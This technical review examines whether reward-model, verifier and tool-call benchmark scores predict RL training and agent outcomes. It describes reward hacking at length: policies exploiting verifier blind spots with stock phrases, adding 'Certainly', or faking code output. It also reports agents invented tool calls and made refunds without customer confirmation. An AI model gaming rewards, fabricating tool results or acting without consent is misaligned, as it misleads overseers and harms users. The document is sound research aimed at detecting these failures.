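The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, one of which left the policy 16 points worse than it started. But among the 14 reward models that remain after excluding the three with low scores, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results is about −0.7. The reward models with the highest scores also had a different starting model from the policy, or had learned from different prompts, so the correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

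Two of the 17 reward models had the same training data and settings but different starting models, so they can be compared directly. Replacing the Tulu-based one with the Llama-based one raised the benchmark score from 68.0 to 72.6 and the best-of-16 score from 53.8 to 56.4. But the score after PPO fell from 60.4 to 54.5, which removed nearly all the benefit of PPO training. Another Llama-based reward model with the same data and settings gave 55.8, so the variation between such runs is much smaller than the drop. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

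The Llama-based reward models did well on the best-of-16 test, which also used answers written by Tulu, so poor judgment of Tulu's answers doesn't by itself explain their poor results in training. They may have given its answers rewards that were too similar, or given misleading rewards to the new kinds of answers that emerged during training, but the published scores don't show which.

Best-of-N sampling largely avoids both problems. It uses only the order of the rewards, so a good answer that ranks first is selected whether its reward is 0.51 or 0.90. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

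Best-of-*N* selection keeps the system close to the original policy, because every candidate comes from that policy. The KL divergence is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is only 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous one, so the final policy can write answers quite unlike those in the reward model's accuracy test. Selection can over-optimise too, as Gao and colleagues found, but usually only with far more than 16 candidates.

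Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observed a similar split. Reward models that did about equally well in best-of-N selection gave different results with PPO, where some policies deteriorated through reward hacking. (The variance in the title is a reward model's uncertainty about a single answer, not the spread between answers.)

A simpler explanation for the plateau among the nine well-matched reward models may be that the preference data or the starting policy limited the scores, so a better reward model could not raise them. A version of Tulu that learned directly from the same data, without a separate reward model, scored 60.3, almost the same as all nine. A team that has reached such a plateau would gain more from new data than from a reward model with a higher benchmark score.

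### When a benchmark does predict training results

A benchmark can be more useful if it tests what the policy is supposed to learn. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark of 8,576 test cases covering ten cultures. They then used 17 reward models to train the same version of Tulu with GRPO and tested the resulting policies on questions about different cultures.

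Scores on their benchmark predicted these results with an *r*² above 0.6, compared with below 0.1 for M-RewardBench, a translated version of a general benchmark. The reward models and policies were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the choice of benchmark. This is good evidence for matching the benchmark to the task, although the experiment used only one starting policy and a language model graded many of the answers.

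The policies in all these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to develop NVIDIA's 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Larger reward models generally trained better policies, but a reward model's higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to a higher policy score on ArenaHard, a test of how well a model answers difficult user requests. Resistance to reward hacking mattered more. None of these experiments directly tested reward variance in the largest current models, so the Pythia correlations may not apply to them.

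### Checks before a full training run

A team that needs a reward model only for best-of-N sampling can shortlist candidates by benchmark score, then compare the answers they select on its own prompts. A team that needs one for training can first eliminate poor candidates with a few quick checks.

The easiest check is to look at where the reward model came from. If it started from a different model than the policy did, or learned from different prompts, its benchmark score may be a poor predictor of how well it will train this policy. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model. This means training a new reward model from the policy's own starting model, with the same preference data and settings.

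Measuring reward variance requires no human labels. The team samples perhaps ten answers from the policy for each of a few hundred training prompts and scores them with the old and new reward models. After putting both sets of rewards on the same overall scale, it calculates the variance for each prompt and takes the average. The theory gives no threshold for sufficient variance, so the team compares the new reward model's average with the old one's. Counting the prompts for which all ten rewards are nearly equal is also useful, because the policy will learn little from those prompts with any of the usual algorithms.

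On-policy accuracy requires labels, because someone has to compare the policy's own answers. Evidence is mixed on whether it predicts better than off-policy accuracy. It predicted better in the Pythia experiment when the artificial reward model is excluded, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage from using the policy's own answers.

Wen and colleagues found that the usefulness of a test case depended on the quality of the answers it compared. For PPO, comparisons between very good and middling answers were the most informative, probably because a policy writes more good answers as it improves. For best-of-N, comparisons between middling and poor answers were more useful. The researchers also got better predictions by labelling more answers for each prompt, even when the total labelling budget stayed the same. A team with money for 1,000 labels should therefore consider using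 fewer prompts with more answers each.

If a candidate passes these checks, the next step is a short trial run, a swap test in which two training runs start from the same policy and use the same prompts, and only the reward model differs. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* used calibration runs of 100 steps and included a placebo for comparison. One edit, which changed the rewards for including a summary and a list of resources, had made the answers 3.8 standard deviations longer by the end. A short run can therefore reveal a large side effect, though it may miss a small one. Training twice with the old reward model gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

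People, or at least an automated judge that wasn't used in training, should judge the answers from both policies. Neither reward model is a fair judge, because each would overrate the policy trained with it. The team should also save each policy at several points during training and judge every saved version. If the reward keeps rising while the independent score falls, over-optimisation has begun, and the team should compare the best saved version from each run instead of the last. A reward model that is ahead after the first few hundred steps may only produce faster early gains, so if the full run will be much longer, the trial should continue until at least one policy has stopped improving.

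## Choosing a verifier for reinforcement learning

A verifier's usual component score is its *error rate*, the share of its verdicts that are wrong, or its accuracy, the share that are right. Several studies from 2026 tested whether this score predicts how good the trained policy will be, and their results seem to conflict. In one, policies improved almost linearly with the verifier's accuracy. In another, cheap verifiers did about as well as expensive ones, and in a third, a verifier with few errors ruined the policy. Much of the conflict arises because the error rate counts different kinds of error together.

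### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it marks a wrong answer right and a *false rejection* when it marks a right answer wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives an example from one set of mathematics problems. A checker with fixed rules rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Checkers with fixed rules tend to reject too many right answers because they have trouble with unexpected formats, such as "1/2" where the answer key has "0.5". Language models tend to accept too many wrong answers, though there are exceptions in both groups.

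### Where accuracy predicted the result

The best evidence that a verifier's accuracy tracks the results of training comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained two policies with each of five verifiers, whose accuracy on PRIME ranged from 73% to 82%. The 8-billion-parameter policy's average score was 34.2 with the least accurate verifier and 41.7 with the most accurate, and the 14-billion-parameter policy's was 40.7 and 47.1. Accuracy on PRIME closely fit the training results, with an R² of 0.937 for the smaller policy and 0.920 for the larger.

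The fit left out a sixth verifier that they also used for training, the rule-based Math-Verify. Adding it lowers R² to about 0.59 for the smaller policy and 0.85 for the larger one. Math-Verify's accuracy on PRIME was only 65.9%, compared with 73.3% for CompassVerifier, a language model. The smaller policy nominally did worse with the more accurate verifier, scoring 34.2 with CompassVerifier and 35.0 with Math-Verify. But that difference is under a point, and the larger policy did better with CompassVerifier.

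PRIME may predict training well because it penalizes a verifier for accepting a "lucky guess", a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, which training could then reinforce. CompassVerifier handled under 5% of lucky guesses correctly, compared with 46% for GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the five verifiers. Accuracy on final answers alone was a poorer guide. CompassVerifier beat Qwen3-8B by that measure, 88.7% to 87.8%, but both policies did worse when trained with CompassVerifier, by 3.0 and 1.5 points. If final-answer accuracy is the component score, this is a small reversal, with no margin of error given.

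### Are cheap verifiers good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes to answer medical questions from HealthBench, where physicians have written a list of criteria for each question. Twelve language models served as verifiers. Accuracy here means agreement with three expensive models, which also graded the trained policies. These are the results on the harder questions:

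| Verifier | Accuracy | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.82 | 0.31 | – | 0.20 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 flash preview | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.78 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
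| Ministral 14B | 0.72 | 0.29 | – | 0.21 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.66 | 0.27 | – | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The table supports the paper's title more than the idea that accuracy doesn't matter. Gemma 4 31B was the most accurate of the twelve verifiers, and grading 1,000 tasks with it cost $0.77, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference models. Without the Qwen3 8B verifier, the correlation between accuracy and the 8B policy's score is about 0.86. On a test that mixed in easier questions it is about 0.67, and it drops to about 0.36 without LFM2. Accuracy was therefore more useful for ruling out bad verifiers than for choosing among good ones.

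The Qwen3 8B verifier is a worrying exception for buyers. Its accuracy was close to Grok 4.20's, but all three policies trained with it ended up worse than before training. It was also more accurate than Ministral 14B, yet produced far worse policies. The cause is unknown. Self-grading can't be the whole explanation, because the two smaller policies also got worse.

Gemma 4 26B and GPT oss 20B show a milder reversal. GPT oss 20B was more accurate by two points on the harder questions and six on the mixed test, but policies of all three sizes scored lower on both when trained with it. Plesner and colleagues did not run controlled repeats, so they can't separate the effect of the verifier from chance in training, though the consistency across sizes makes chance a less likely explanation.

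### Two verifiers, one bad habit

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. A *random* error depends only on whether the answer is right. A *systematic* error depends on something else about the question or answer, such as its format or a particular word. Training can teach a policy to trigger systematic errors, for example by writing that word, but not random ones.

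Suppose a policy attempts 98% of the problems it receives and gets 60% of those right. For the other 2%, it writes "The result is clear from the above" and gives no answer. Verifier A gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. Verifier B always accepts this stock phrase but is otherwise always right.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 90% | 98% |
| Average reward for working it out | 0.58 | 0.60 |
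| Average reward for the stock phrase | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Policy's accuracy if it always does what pays best | 60% | 0% |
| Verifier's accuracy on that policy | 90% | 0% |

Replacing verifier A with verifier B raises the component score by eight points but ruins the policy trained with it. Learning to write the phrase that B wrongly rewards is easier than learning to answer correctly, so training teaches the policy to write the phrase. This is reward hacking. B's error rate before training didn't reveal the problem because the phrase was rare then.

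A small change to B would prevent this failure. If B accepted the phrase only half the time, the phrase would earn an average reward of 0.50, less than genuine attempts at the task, and training would discourage it. The failure also would not occur if the policy never wrote the phrase, because training would have nothing to reinforce.

False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances. If a verifier rejected every right answer written as a fraction, the policy would learn to write decimals, and the false rejections would then stop. Rejecting every right answer in geometry would be worse, because the policy would get no reward for learning geometry.

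With random errors, a right answer earns 1 minus the false-rejection rate on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-acceptance rate. The difference between them is

*J* = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

For verifier A, *J* is 0.8, so in the simplest theory the policy learns at about 80% of normal speed. Correct answers get more reward on average than wrong ones as long as *J* is above zero. The formula doesn't apply to verifier B, whose errors depend on what the policy writes.

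### Planting the errors on purpose

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random verifier errors on short programming tasks. When they reversed all the verdicts on a prompt's answers 20% of the time, the policy's scores late in training stayed within a percentage point of those from error-free training, but the uncertainty range was wider, from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

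The way errors were grouped also affected the score. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the best score was 0.891 when the errors affected all of a prompt's answers together and 0.864 when they affected single answers, compared with 0.900 for error-free training. Reversing every verdict on a prompt occasionally moves the policy in the wrong direction, but correct updates outnumber wrong ones. Reversing single verdicts also distorts the comparison between answers. The 0.864 score comes from only two runs, so its exact value is uncertain.

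Random errors sometimes do more harm than this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which one Qwen model still learned well with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%, even though *J* was still 0.4.

Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When it rejected right answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, the policy dropped the formatting and eventually did about as well as usual. False acceptances were more dangerous. One verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the policies trained with these verifiers reached final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an error-free verifier. The first policy mostly added "Certainly" to ordinary working, while the second began writing imitation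 computer code and making up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

In the same experiments, a verifier that made strictly fewer errors than another led to a worse result. The verifier with more errors accepted wrong answers close to the right number on either side, and the policy stopped improving early. The one with fewer errors accepted near misses unevenly around the right number, and the policy collapsed. A likely reason is that uneven tolerance rewards aiming to one side, whereas aiming for the right number is still the best strategy when the tolerance is even.

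Those errors were artificial, but Egashira and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues on ordinary verifiers for mathematics. Language-model verifiers were more accurate than fixed rules on a fixed set of answers, but policies trained with them exploited them more easily and ended up worse. Gupta and Joshi add that this happened with a fine-tuned model that wrote out its judgements, and that a model that only classified answers resisted exploitation. Using rules first and then a language model gained 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter.

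### Measuring the damage exactly

In most training runs, nobody knows the true score of every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where the researchers could calculate it. A 4-billion-parameter policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, by citing some of the request's ten features. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could work out exactly which features had determined each decision. An explanation's true score was high if it cited those features and few others.

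They then damaged the verifier in seven ways and recorded the true score throughout training. Their component score was *selection error*, the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The policy's true score was 0.731 before training. Where there are two results, they come from separate runs:

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.000 | 0.838, 0.905 |
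| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

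In most of the table, more selection error comes with a worse policy, so the component score largely tracks the whole-system result. In the last row, though, replacing the verifier that checks only the decision with the one that checks sufficiency cuts selection error by more than half, and the true score falls. The less accurate verifier did less damage because the policy learned almost nothing from it. In 137 of 150 steps, it gave all the answers to a prompt the same reward. This reversal is fragile, because on different hardware the true score fell as much in one run with the decision-only verifier as in a run with the sufficiency verifier.

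The sufficiency verifier had a blind spot like verifier B's. Citing extra features never lowered the reward, so the policy learned to cite about eight when three would do. On new cases, the verifier scored these explanations 0.940 on average, while their true score was 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of selection error reaching the policy, verifiers that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrated them. A second set of experiments reproduced the direction of this result but not the amount of damage. The damage from the sufficiency verifier was 0.22 in the original experiments and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten later runs.

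The random errors in this table look far more harmful than those in the programming experiments, partly because the error rates are percentages of different things. With ten features per explanation, misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations. A tolerance of "15% noise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the 15% is a percentage of.

### When the grader or the rubric is wrong

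For open-ended questions, the verifier is often a language model that checks an answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical questions, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong one on 92.1%.

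With the weak grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Of the criteria that this grader newly marked as met at each stage, the whole panel rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. Often the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. With the strong grader, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

The grader's component score is its agreement with the panel, and the grader with higher agreement trained the better policy, so this isn't a reversal. The score that rose and the one that stalled both measure the policy. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other was still improving at 0.316. The cheap-verifier runs lasted only about 100 steps, so they may have ended too early to show a similar decline, though steps in the two studies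 aren't directly comparable.

A better grader couldn't fix flaws in the rubric. Gupta and Joshi distinguish *verifier error*, where the grader misapplies the criteria, from *specification error*, where the criteria themselves leave out or misdescribe what people want. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for specification error by asking the panel to compare the policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without it.

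The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised false or unnecessary claims. The panel that judged the answers was made up of language models, so people might have judged differently. But if the panel was right, even a grader that applied the rubrics perfectly would train the policy towards the wrong kind of answer.

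Sometimes changing a verifier's instructions is easier than replacing the verifier. Wang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, first to check only the final answer and then to check the reasoning too. Checking the reasoning too raised the two policies' average scores by 4.6 and 3.9 points.

### What a verifier report should contain

A useful report gives false acceptances and false rejections separately and states the denominator of each percentage. For example, 10.3% of all GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the medical rubrics were false acceptances, which is different from the percentage of unmet criteria it accepted. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. Measured this way, Verifier B's accuracy would be 98% at the start and 0% at the end.

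The report should also describe the false acceptances, because an overall rate doesn't show whether a hundred of them are unrelated errors or come from one phrase that always works. *No Free Checker* recommends searching deliberately for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Empty answers, single punctuation marks and stock openings are good places to start, since some language models have accepted a lone colon. For each pattern the verifier accepts, the team should check how often the policy already produces it and whether it gets a higher reward than an honest attempt.

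*No Free Checker* proposes estimating how much of the improvement is real by dividing the gain measured by a separate panel by the gain measured by the training verifier. If the training reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70 while the panel's score rises from 0.38 to 0.44, the ratio is 0.06 / 0.30, so only a fifth of the gain appears in the panel's score. The report should give both gains as well as the ratio, which becomes unreliable when the training gain is small. As with a reward model, the report should also cover several saved versions of the policy.

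If there is a rubric, the report should include it and a comparison like Mahmoud and colleagues', in which strong judges assess the same answers with and without it. If strong judges using the rubric disagree with the training verifier, the team needs a better verifier. If the judges' preferences change without the rubric, the team should rewrite it before looking for a better judge.

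## Choosing a model for its tool calls

The model inside an agent decides which tool to call, what to put in the call and when to stop. Many benchmarks score these calls one at a time, but a customer who wants a refund needs a series of calls to go right, along with the messages in between.

### Scores for single calls

The *valid-call rate* is the share of calls the harness can carry out. A call is valid if the tool exists, the arguments have the right names and types, and everything the call refers to exists. A valid call can still be a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong order.

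*Exact match* is stricter because it compares the function and its arguments with a reference call. The best-known test of tool calls is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains that BFCL parses a call and checks its function, parameters and types. In multi-turn tasks, BFCL also checks the state of a simulated environment, such as a file system, so its multi-turn score is closer to a whole-system score.

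Some BFCL questions come with no suitable tool, and any answer without a call counts as correct. A model can therefore score well on these questions because it fails to produce a valid call. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested Phi-4-mini, a small model that wrote its calls in a format BFCL's software couldn't read. It scored 0% in every category that needed a call and 100% at declining to make one.

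*Next-turn success* is the share of steps, both messages and tool calls, that a judge accepts when the model starts each step from the correct record of the task.

### How errors build up

A next-turn test is *open-loop*: it restores the correct history before every step. If an agent looks up the wrong customer at step 3, it loses one point in the test, and step 4 starts with the right customer's record. In actual use, every later step would concern the wrong customer. Only a *closed-loop* test, in which the agent continues from its own earlier steps, can measure that damage. Open-loop tests of self-driving software have the same problem.

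An agent's success rate is usually estimated by multiplying the accuracies of its steps. If a task takes 20 independent steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the task, the agent succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of tasks.

Real errors are rarely independent, so agents whose models score 95% on single steps can have very different success rates on whole tasks. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of tasks, the agent succeeds in the other 95%. If every task contains exactly one step that the model always gets wrong, such as issuing the refund, the agent never succeeds.

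The correct history can also inflate that score, because a model can imitate the good turns in it. If accuracy falls to 90% when the model has only its own history, the same calculation gives 12%. Recovering from errors raises the result. If an agent repairs four out of five errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and the calculation gives about 82% (0.99²⁰).

A model's ability to recover from invalid calls can matter a great deal. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 4 Maverick a plan written in advance for each of 200 BFCL tasks. Only 10 runs had no invalid calls, but 148 succeeded. In a typical repair, the harness rejected an attempt to delete a contact, so the agent looked up the contact's identifier and tried again.

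Without the plan, the share of runs free of invalid calls rose from 5% to 37%, but the success rate fell from 74% to 27%. The same reversal occurred with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. This test changed the agent's instructions rather than its model, but it shows that a validity score can be badly misleading when errors are easy to repair. Validity matters more when a failed call costs money or has effects the agent can't undo.

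### Better turns, no finished workflows

*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, by researchers at the communications company Dialpad, gives the most direct comparison of next-turn and whole-task performance. They fine-tuned four open models on simulated customer-support conversations, in which one copy of GPT-5 played the customer and another played the agent. Two other models checked the 1,800 conversations and rejected 773.

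The researchers held back 84 conversations for testing, 77 of which required tools. These 84 contained 542 agent turns, made up of 376 messages and 166 tool calls. In the next-turn test, each model was given the correct history and produced the next turn, and a language model judged that turn. In the closed-loop test, each model worked through the conversations with its own earlier turns as the history.

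| Before → after fine-tuning | Next-turn success | Exactly correct tool calls | Tool workflows finished without unresolved errors | Tool workflows judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2% → 50.7% | 3.6% → 13.9% | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.1% → 54.6% | 5.4% → 18.1% | 0 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.1% → 41.1% | 3.0% → 0.0% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.5% → 44.5% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

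Average next-turn success rose from 28.5% to 47.7%, but this gain did not transfer to whole workflows. None of the 77 tool workflows was judged successful for any model, before or after training. To succeed, the agent had to meet the customer's goal and follow company policy, so even the 11 workflows that finished without unresolved tool errors were judged failures.

Messages accounted for about nine-tenths of the overall next-turn gain. They made up more than two-thirds of the turns, and their success rate rose by 25 points on average, compared with 6 points for tool calls.

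An average score can rise even as a model makes fewer exactly correct tool calls. Gemma 3 4B's next-turn score doubled while its exactly correct calls fell from 3.0% to zero, a loss of only five calls out of 166. The more lenient judge's score for its tool calls rose from 9.6% to 19.3%. Exact calls were still the better guide to finishing a workflow. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B gained about the same on next turns, but only Qwen3 4B improved on exact calls and completed any workflows.

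The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the models were so bad at calling tools that a real improvement might not have shown. The workflows needed about two calls each. At 18% accuracy per call, the best model would get both right about 3% of the time, which could still produce no successes in 77 attempts. The closed-loop test allowed two retries but accepted only the reference calls, and the simulated customer followed a fixed script, so a different but equally good way to reach the customer's goal could fail. All the data were synthetic and came from one company, so the result shows that large next-turn gains can leave whole tasks unfinished, but not how often this happens with more capable models.

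### Whether to call at all

A score based only on the tool calls an agent makes misses the calls it should have made but didn't, and unnecessary calls can still get full marks. Whether a call is necessary depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary for a model only if all ten of its answers were right.

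When the models were given a calculator, their decisions about whether to call it disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. With a search tool, they disagreed on 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly made needless calls, while Llama 3.2 3B mostly skipped needed ones. Some of the skipped calls did no harm, because the standard is strict enough that a model that is right nine times out of ten still "needs" the calculator.

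Newer models also make both mistakes. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made wasted calls and missed useful ones. Telling a model to make fewer calls is a poor fix. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such prompts also suppressed calls on hard tasks, where each skipped call reduced accuracy more than on easy tasks.

Even a needed call achieves nothing if the model ignores the result. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool and 250 that didn't. Two of the smaller models show why the rate of calling is a poor guide:

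| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Called a tool when one was needed | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Called the right tool and used its result correctly | 47.3% | 65.3% |
| Called a tool when none was needed | 98.4% | 0.0% |

Llama made more of the needed calls than Qwen, but it ignored the result on 30% of the questions that required a tool, compared with 5% for Qwen. Soni deliberately made the test hard by having the tools return values that contradicted what a model had probably memorized, so models probably ignore results less often in ordinary use. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the right tool and used its result correctly on 86% of the questions that needed one.

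Agents can also make valid calls and combine the results badly. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about batches of welds, such as which of eight weld cycles showed the most wear. The answer key came from the same tools the agents used, so any wrong answer was the agent's error. Three Anthropic models were correct on all 18 attempts, while GPT-4.1 was correct on seven. In some failures, which need not involve an invalid call, the agent loaded all the cycles at once, although the measuring tools read only the last one loaded, and then named the first cycle on the list.

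### Training that raised the scores and did harm

Kovalenko and Redchych found a true reversal. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to use simulated office tools, such as a calendar and a mailbox. They then trained another version on data in which 1,500 of the examples offered a tool on the right topic that couldn't do the job, so the correct response was to decline. They tested both versions on BFCL, on harder office tasks, and in a simulated online shop whose tools neither version had seen in training.

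| | Original training | With added examples of declining |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL average | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| Harder office tasks completed | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Shop tasks completed | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| Payments, cancellations and refunds made without the customer's confirmation | 24 | 64 |

Most of the BFCL gain came from questions on which the model should decline to call a tool, where accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.6%. In the shop, the model began to make purchases and refunds without asking the customer first. Success on refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. The researchers suggest that the new examples taught the model to choose between calling a tool and declining, which made it less likely to ask first.

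With 547 shop tasks, chance in the selection of tasks is unlikely to explain a drop of almost nine points. Only further training runs could show how much results vary between runs. The same replacement model would have slightly helped a team with an office assistant and harmed a team with a shop.

A model can also do harm by inventing tool calls. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason before calling tools. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. They also gave it requests it could not fulfil with the tools it had. When it had no tools, the share of answers in which it made up a tool or its output rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. When it had only an irrelevant tool, the share in which it misused that tool or invented another rose from 54.7% to 100%.

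This is a reversal for a product only if users make impossible requests often enough. Suppose a completed task and an honest refusal are worth the same, and the BFCL results represent possible requests and the no-tool results impossible ones. The trained model would then do worse overall if more than about 15% of requests were impossible.

Training without the written reasoning raised invented calls much less, to 41.4% with no tools available. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is closely associated with the problem. But the model trained this way also improved much less at the training task, with a reward of 0.28 compared with 0.45, so its invented calls may have risen less partly because it learned less. Newer models start with lower rates of invented calls. With no tools available, Qwen3-32B invented calls in 5.1% of answers with its reasoning mode off and 8.8% with it on.

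Both cases involve small open models and simulated tools. They show that training can raise a leaderboard score while harming the agent, but not how common this is among leading models.

### When leaderboards track whole tasks

Some evidence supports using the leaderboards. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models on BFCL and on two versions of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The last column averages the success rates on the two τ-bench versions.

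| Model | BFCL | τ-bench average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77.6% | 36.4% |
| Simia 8B | 43.1% | 39.6% |
| MUA-RL 8B | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| LoopTool 8B | 68.7% | 23.9% |
| MidTool 8B | 73.7% | 27.0% |
| EnvFactory 8B | 77.6% | 33.4% |

Across the five sizes of Qwen3, scores on BFCL and τ-bench always rise together. The other five models are all about the same size, but different groups trained them for use as agents. Among these models, the correlation is about −0.6, mainly because Simia did best on τ-bench and worst on BFCL. Without Simia, it is about 0.2. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little.

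This is probably because a larger model is better at most things, so almost any test will rank different sizes correctly. Specialised training can improve one skill without improving another. BFCL is therefore more useful for choosing between sizes of the same model than for the harder but common choice between models of one size that different groups have fine-tuned.

Training can still raise both scores. Hu and colleagues' own method improved every size of Qwen3, by 3 to 12 points on BFCL and 20 to 41 on τ-bench, though the training data included some of the τ-bench airline tasks. *APIGen-MT* (2025) reports a 70-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o on both benchmarks. Its lead was 34 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks but only about 3 on τ-bench, so the size of a lead on one benchmark may not predict its size on the other, even when the same model leads on both.

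The overall BFCL score also combines abilities that can conflict. *BenchScope* (2026) compared 109 models and found that those with higher scores for declining to call a tool on BFCL's "live" questions tended to score lower in most other categories. A team should therefore compare models on the categories closest to its product. For a customer-service agent, for example, multi-turn scores matter more than scores for writing a single call in Java.

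### Cheaper tests that keep the model's mistakes

Much of the work on predicting closed-loop results from tests that are easier to run concerns agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives two reasons why a next-step score can fail to predict whether these agents succeed. The agent may reach screens that never appear in the reference run, and several actions may be right where the reference run records only one.

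Keeping the model's own history helps with the first problem. *UI-S1* (2025) introduced a test that does this, and its scores predicted success in live environments with an R² of 0.934, while two ordinary next-step tests correlated only weakly with live success. Accepting several correct actions at each step helps with the second problem. *OpenCUA* (2025) did this, and its test scores had a clear positive correlation with live success when agents had at most 15 steps. That limit leaves agents little room to recover from mistakes, and a next-step test can't measure recovery.

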